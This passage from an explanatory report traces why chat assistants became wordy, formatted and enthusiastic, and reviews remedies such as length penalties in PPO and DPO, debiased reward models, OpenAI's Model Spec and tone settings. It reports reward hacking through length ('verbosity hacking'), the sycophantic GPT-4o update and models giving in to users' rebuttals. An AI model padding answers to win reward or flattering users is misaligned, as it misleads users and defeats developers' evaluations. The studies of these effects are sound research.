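The site's users differ from the public. Singh and colleagues note that software developers are overrepresented and that an early set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer. Users' tastes in style may differ too, since raters in two research datasets rewarded politeness while Arena voters apparently didn't. An assistant tuned mainly on Arena votes should therefore have become wordier without becoming more polite. Counting polite phrases in successive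 models' answers would be an easy first test, although companies could also train for politeness on purpose.

### Leaderboards and preference tuning

People who blame leaderboards for the drift often cite evidence about preference tuning rather than leaderboards, such as the experiments with PPO and DPO or Meta's test with heart reactions. Companies would have tuned their models on preferences even without a public ranking.

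The two claims also need different tests. To test the effect of preference tuning, a company can compare its assistant's answers before and after that stage of training. To test the effect of leaderboards, it would have to repeat the tuning without Arena's votes, choose between versions without Arena's ratings, and compare the resulting answers with the original assistant's. It could find that preference tuning caused most of the extra length and that leaderboards caused almost none.

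Singh and colleagues estimated how much Arena data improves a model's win rate. Caoui estimated how much users gained from the newer style but did not examine what had produced it. Neither study estimated the effect of leaderboards on style. Caoui thinks that companies "monitor and respond to" Arena users' feedback, but infers this from how prominently the companies mention their rankings in announcements and marketing.

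A leaderboard can also influence a company's decision without changing what users get. Suppose a company releases the chattier of two model versions because it ranks higher on Chatbot Arena. If the company's own A/B test would have favoured the same version, users would have got the chattier assistant anyway. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 did well in the company's own A/B test.

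## What developers did to reduce length, formatting and enthusiasm

Developers have tried to make answers shorter, less formatted and less enthusiastic through training, written rules for their models, system prompts and settings that users can change. A change in training affects every answer, while a setting helps only the people who find it. Researchers have published tests of the training methods, mostly on small open models. For the commercial assistants, the evidence is mainly companies' announcements and a few outside measurements.

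### Penalising length in training

The simplest remedy is to subtract a small amount, α, from the reward for every token. In the earlier worked example, a reward that rose by 0.002 per token lengthened the average answer by 800 tokens when β was 0.1. With the penalty, the increase becomes

$$\text{shift} = \frac{(0.002 - \alpha) \times 200^2}{\beta}$$

Setting the penalty α to 0.001 halves the increase from 800 tokens to 400, and setting it to 0.002 cancels the increase. At 0.0025, tuning would cut the average answer from 400 tokens to 200. Tuning amplifies a small error in the penalty just as it amplifies the raters' small preference, so a developer has to find the right value by trial and error.

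Park and colleagues, whose experiments showed that DPO can double the length of answers, also built a penalty into DPO. There is no separate reward to subtract it from, so they added it to the training objective and derived the loss again. The new loss has two extra terms at the end:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)} + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\right)$$

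Here $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ are the lengths of the winning and losing answers in tokens. With the extra terms, length accounts for part of a long answer's win, so the model learns less from that win. Suppose α is 0.01, a value that Park and colleagues used for dialogue, and the winner is 100 tokens longer. At the start of training both logarithms are zero, so the expression in brackets is 1, where ordinary DPO would have 0. The training signal from a pair has strength 1 − σ, which falls from 0.5 to 0.27. If the winner is instead 100 tokens shorter, the signal rises to 0.73, which is 2.7 times as strong as the signal from the longer winner.

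With the penalty, answers became only slightly longer than they were before DPO. GPT-4 judged whether they were better than the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the penalty slightly raised the win rate for dialogue and slightly lowered it for summaries, but neither change was statistically significant.

The penalty worked better than keeping answers short by raising β. When both methods produced answers of the same length, the penalised models' win rates were close to 20 per cent higher for dialogue and 15 per cent higher for summaries. A high β limits every change that training makes to the model, including the useful ones.

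Park and colleagues also compared two dialogue training runs, one using ordinary DPO and the other adding a length penalty. Ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, but its answers kept getting longer. The penalised run improved steadily over two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers almost half as long. The researchers suggest that ordinary DPO learns to write more because that is easy, then fails to learn harder things. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from a single 2.8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4 as the judge.

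In the same experiments, the DPO model's implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the variation in that reward on the tuned model's own answers. A developer who checked for length bias only in the training data would therefore have found almost none.

More recent reinforcement learning methods penalize answers only beyond a certain length. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) describes such a penalty for open-ended tasks, where no program can check the answer. Once the visible answer passes a set length, the penalty grows with the answer's length until it reaches −1. Tasks with checkable answers have no length penalty, presumably because padding can't turn a wrong answer into a right one.

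A length rule can make answers worse if it removes useful text. *How2Everything* (2026) reports on models trained to write step-by-step instructions, with and without a reward for staying near the length of a reference answer. The reference answers averaged 97 tokens.

| Model | Length reward | Benchmark score | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 43.5 | 98 |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 54.4 | 130 |
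| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 48.6 | 97 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 67.0 | 149 |

The length reward worked almost perfectly, but the larger model scored 18 points lower with it. The paper attributes those points to "verbosity hacking", meaning that longer answers earned a higher score without being better. This may be right, because the benchmark score was also the main training reward, and a model can learn to raise the score it is trained on without improving its answers. But fifty more tokens of instructions may also contain a step that the reader needs. The scores don't show how much of the 18-point drop was a real loss of quality, which could be none of it or all of it.

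### Separating style from content in the reward model

A length penalty lowers the reward by the same amount for every token, useful or not. Developers can instead train a reward model that doesn't favor length. In *ODIN* (2024), Lichang Chen, Chen Zhu and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one for quality and one for length, whose sum has to predict the raters' choices. An extra term in the loss pushes the length output to track the number of tokens and the quality output to be uncorrelated with it. The developer then discards the length output and trains the assistant on the quality output.

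On a test set of human preferences, one measure of rank correlation between reward and answer length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while the reward model's accuracy in predicting the raters' choices fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 per cent. The raters had chosen the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs, so a model that doesn't use length should lose some accuracy.

The new reward model still did worse than chance when raters had preferred the shorter answer. It agreed with them 45.4 per cent of the time, up from 39.3 per cent for the ordinary model. When raters had preferred the longer answer, agreement fell from 86.8 to 82.4 per cent. The new model may have kept some bias towards features that go with length. It may also be responding to real quality, since longer answers often contain more information.

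Eight college students then compared answers from assistants trained with the new reward model to answers from assistants trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. At similar lengths, they preferred the answers from assistants trained with the new model. They were told to consider brevity, among other things, so they were probably less tolerant of padding than the average Arena voter.

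Zhang and colleagues applied the same method to bold text and lists. This was harder because bold text appeared in fewer than 2 per cent of the answers in their data, so many training batches contained none and the correlation between bold text and reward was unstable. They solved this by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the correlation term for the rest. They also tried the cruder method of deleting every pair with formatting.

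In the table, the two columns after the treatment column show how often the reward model chose the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer. The last four columns show its accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, after the researchers removed pairs that differed in formatting.

| Treatment | Bold | Lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
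| None | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Separate bold, without grouping | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Separate bold, with grouping | 54.5% | – | 98.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 88.6% |
| Separate bold and lists, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |
| Delete all formatted pairs | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |

All four treatments nearly removed the bias, but two clearly made the reward model less accurate. Deleting formatted pairs discarded 57 per cent of the data, and accuracy fell in every category. Separating bold text without grouping lowered accuracy by up to 14 points. With grouping, accuracy fell by at most about one point in any category and rose in others, so removing a preference for formatting need not make a reward model worse. Zhang and colleagues did not train an assistant with the corrected model, so the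 effect on an assistant's answers remains untested.

Progress since then has been modest. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a reward model whose scores depend less on length than earlier models' scores did. On a hard test in which attractive presentation competes with quality, its two versions were right 60.4 and 59.2 per cent of the time, gains of 2.7 and 2.0 points.

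Changing the reward has shortened answers in some larger models. *Writing-Zero* (2025) covers creative writing by a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training with an ordinary reward model, its responses had an average length of 1,872, and the explanation or praise of its own work averaged 417. With a different reward model and training algorithm, the averages were 1,292 and 58. If the totals include these comments, shorter comments account for about three-fifths of the reduction.

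Rewards based on checks that a program can run also help keep answers short. According to *RLAR* (2026), models trained with GPT-5 as the judge wrote answers 30 per cent longer than models that learned partly from rule-based rewards. Rules can check a sum or a piece of code, but they can't check advice about a difficult colleague, and chat assistants have the most freedom to write at length in answers of that kind. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still calls exploiting writing style, especially length, the most common way models earn reward without doing better work.

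### What OpenAI's written policy asks for

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document that sets out how the company wants the models behind all of its products to behave, including those that other firms use through the API.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, included the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits", according to *Introducing the Model Spec*. Thoroughness and efficiency often conflict, and the rule doesn't help much in choosing between GPT-5's thorough 580-word answer about statins and GPT-4's shorter, arguably more efficient one.

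The February 2025 version of the Model Spec covered style at more length. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a section called "Be approachable", which makes a warm and empathetic style the default, and another with guidance on formatting. The same version included the rule "Don't be sycophantic", which thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists among the rules for dealing with users.

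The rule was about two months old when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. *SpecEval* (2025) uses that update as its example of a gap between a developer's specification and how its models behave.

OpenAI doesn't claim that its models always follow the Model Spec. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, calls the Spec partly a description and partly a target for training and evaluation. The Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI wanted on a given date, but not of the answers users got.

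### System prompts and settings

System prompts are a faster remedy. Anthropic publishes the ones it uses in its Claude apps, so outsiders can see which habits it has tried to suppress. In the July 2024 prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told the model to skip filler such as "Certainly!" at the start of an answer. In the May 2025 prompt for Claude 4, it told the model not to open by praising the user's question and not to use lists in casual conversation.

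Such instructions suggest that the trained model still had the habit, since there would otherwise be little reason to forbid it. They also work only where the system prompt includes them. A firm that uses Claude through the API writes its own system prompt, so it gets the model's trained style unless it adds similar instructions.

With GPT-5, OpenAI let software developers choose the length of the visible answer through a verbosity parameter with low, medium and high settings. This is separate from the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before answering, so a developer can ask for long reasoning and a short answer.

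Ordinary users got controls later. In November 2025, ChatGPT added tone presets such as Professional, Candid and Quirky. In December, Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm* reported separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm and emojis, each with the options "More", "Less" and "Default". Users could also adjust headers and lists.

Settings handle differences in taste better than a new default does, because any single default disappoints some users. By Caoui's estimates, about a quarter of Arena users prefer shorter answers and nearly half prefer fewer emojis. But people who never change the settings still get the default, so the average answer stays almost the same unless many people change them. Tech Digest gives no figures on how many did.

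### Announced changes, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's announcements of style changes give a rough history of what it was trying to correct:

- January 2025: more emojis in GPT-4o.
- March 2025: "fewer emojis" and fewer levels of Markdown in GPT-4o.
- April 2025: the flattering GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days.
- August 2025: GPT-5, which OpenAI presented as less effusive than GPT-4o and less fond of unnecessary emojis.
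- Later in 2025: a warmer GPT-5, after users complained that it felt cold.
- November 2025: GPT-5.1, "warmer by default".
- May 2026: an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model in ChatGPT and the API.

OpenAI (2026) said that the last of these would bring "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" and sound more natural in everyday conversation.

OpenAI reversed direction on tone several times. It reduced emojis two months after increasing them, and made GPT-5 warmer soon after making it more restrained. From March 2025 onwards, whenever OpenAI mentioned formatting in an announcement, it promised less of it. It was still promising fewer bullets 14 months later, which suggests that the earlier corrections hadn't lasted or that newer models were overusing bullets again. The notes contain no measurements, so they don't show how much any update changed the answers.

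### Whether visible answers became shorter

The sharpest drop in the available measurements comes from two multiple-choice physics questions. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn, 2026) put them to OpenAI models through the API, 40 times each, and left GPT-5's verbosity at its default of medium. One question asked for the speed of a basketball at the bottom of a ramp. The other showed a ball swinging on a string and asked which path it would follow if the string broke.

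The table gives the median length of the visible answers, in characters, and the median delay before the first visible token on the ramp question. The last column shows answers to the ramp question after the user challenged an earlier answer that the researchers had invented and placed in the conversation.

| Model and reasoning effort | Delay, seconds | Ramp | String | Ramp, after a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
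| GPT-4.1 | 0.4 | 1,432 | 642 | 1,140 |
| o4-mini | 6.7 | 353 | 200 | 426 |
| o3 | 9.2 | 602 | 333 | 1,068 |
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.9 | 385 | 200 | 481 |
| GPT-5, low | 5.3 | 255 | 207 | 472 |
| GPT-5, medium | 9.4 | 205 | 193 | 425 |
| GPT-5, high | 22.3 | 184 | 196 | 386 |

GPT-4.1's answer to the ramp question was about eight times as long as GPT-5's at high effort. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4.1 had to work through the energy equations in its answer, while GPT-5 did 22 seconds of hidden reasoning first and could then state the result in a sentence or two.

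GPT-5 at minimal effort helps to separate the effect of hidden reasoning from a real change in style. It began its answer after 0.9 seconds, so it can't have reasoned for long, and it solved the problem about as well as GPT-4.1. Both models usually treated the basketball as a solid sphere (in 87.5 and 85 per cent of attempts) and rarely chose the better answer for a hollow one. But GPT-5's answers were 1,047 characters shorter. That is about 84 per cent of the 1,248-character drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 at high effort, so most of the drop occurred without much hidden reasoning.

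Hidden reasoning didn't reliably shorten answers either. On the string question, GPT-5's answers were about 200 characters long at every level of effort. On the ramp question, the smaller GPT-5-mini's answers grew from 235 characters to 375 as its effort increased. o3 reasoned for as long as GPT-5 did at medium effort but wrote nearly three times as much. OpenAI must have changed something else, perhaps by training GPT-5 to be brief, but this comparison isn't enough to identify the cause.

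The results come from only two physics questions, and a multiple-choice question can usually be answered briefly. OpenAI had made the model terse on simple technical questions, but the chat version of GPT-5 was wordier than GPT-4o and used bold text more consistently.

Evidence on newer models is just as mixed. GPT-5.2 was among the tersest models that Borisov and colleagues tested, but in 2026 Alibaba's small vision models still gave answers almost as long and structured as before.

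Dunlap and colleagues also measured how easily the models gave in to the user, which relates more to flattery than to length. For each pair of possible answers, they had the user object to one and insist on the other, then did the reverse. A model that agrees both times is deferring to the user instead of relying on the physics. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-4.1 scored 0.43 on the ramp question and GPT-5 scored 0.03 or less.

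This improvement depended on whether the model could solve the problem. GPT-5-nano, the smallest version, often misread the picture of the ball and string, and scored 1.00 on that question at every level of effort. GPT-5 at minimal effort scored 0 on it, but mostly because it stuck to whichever answer the researchers had attributed to it, right or wrong, and not because it had a good reason to disagree with the user.

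### Users' reactions to plainer assistants

After OpenAI reduced the enthusiasm of its answers, some users complained that GPT-5 was cold, and the company brought back GPT-4o for paying subscribers soon after removing it. Borisov and colleagues cite research in which people preferred short answers for simple tasks. That preference may be about length and the complaints about tone, since someone can want a one-line answer about Jupiter and still miss a friendly tone when talking about a bad day.

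GPT-4o's return doesn't show that most users preferred it, but OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer and kept warmth as the default in GPT-5.1. Users who wanted a more restrained style had to choose it in the settings.

Less formatting can also lose a model votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted the French rankings for formatting, GPT-5.3 rose from 45th place to 27th, while models that format heavily, such as Mistral's from December 2025 and March 2026, fell by more than 20 places. A company that follows the unadjusted ranking would still have a reason to restore the formatting.
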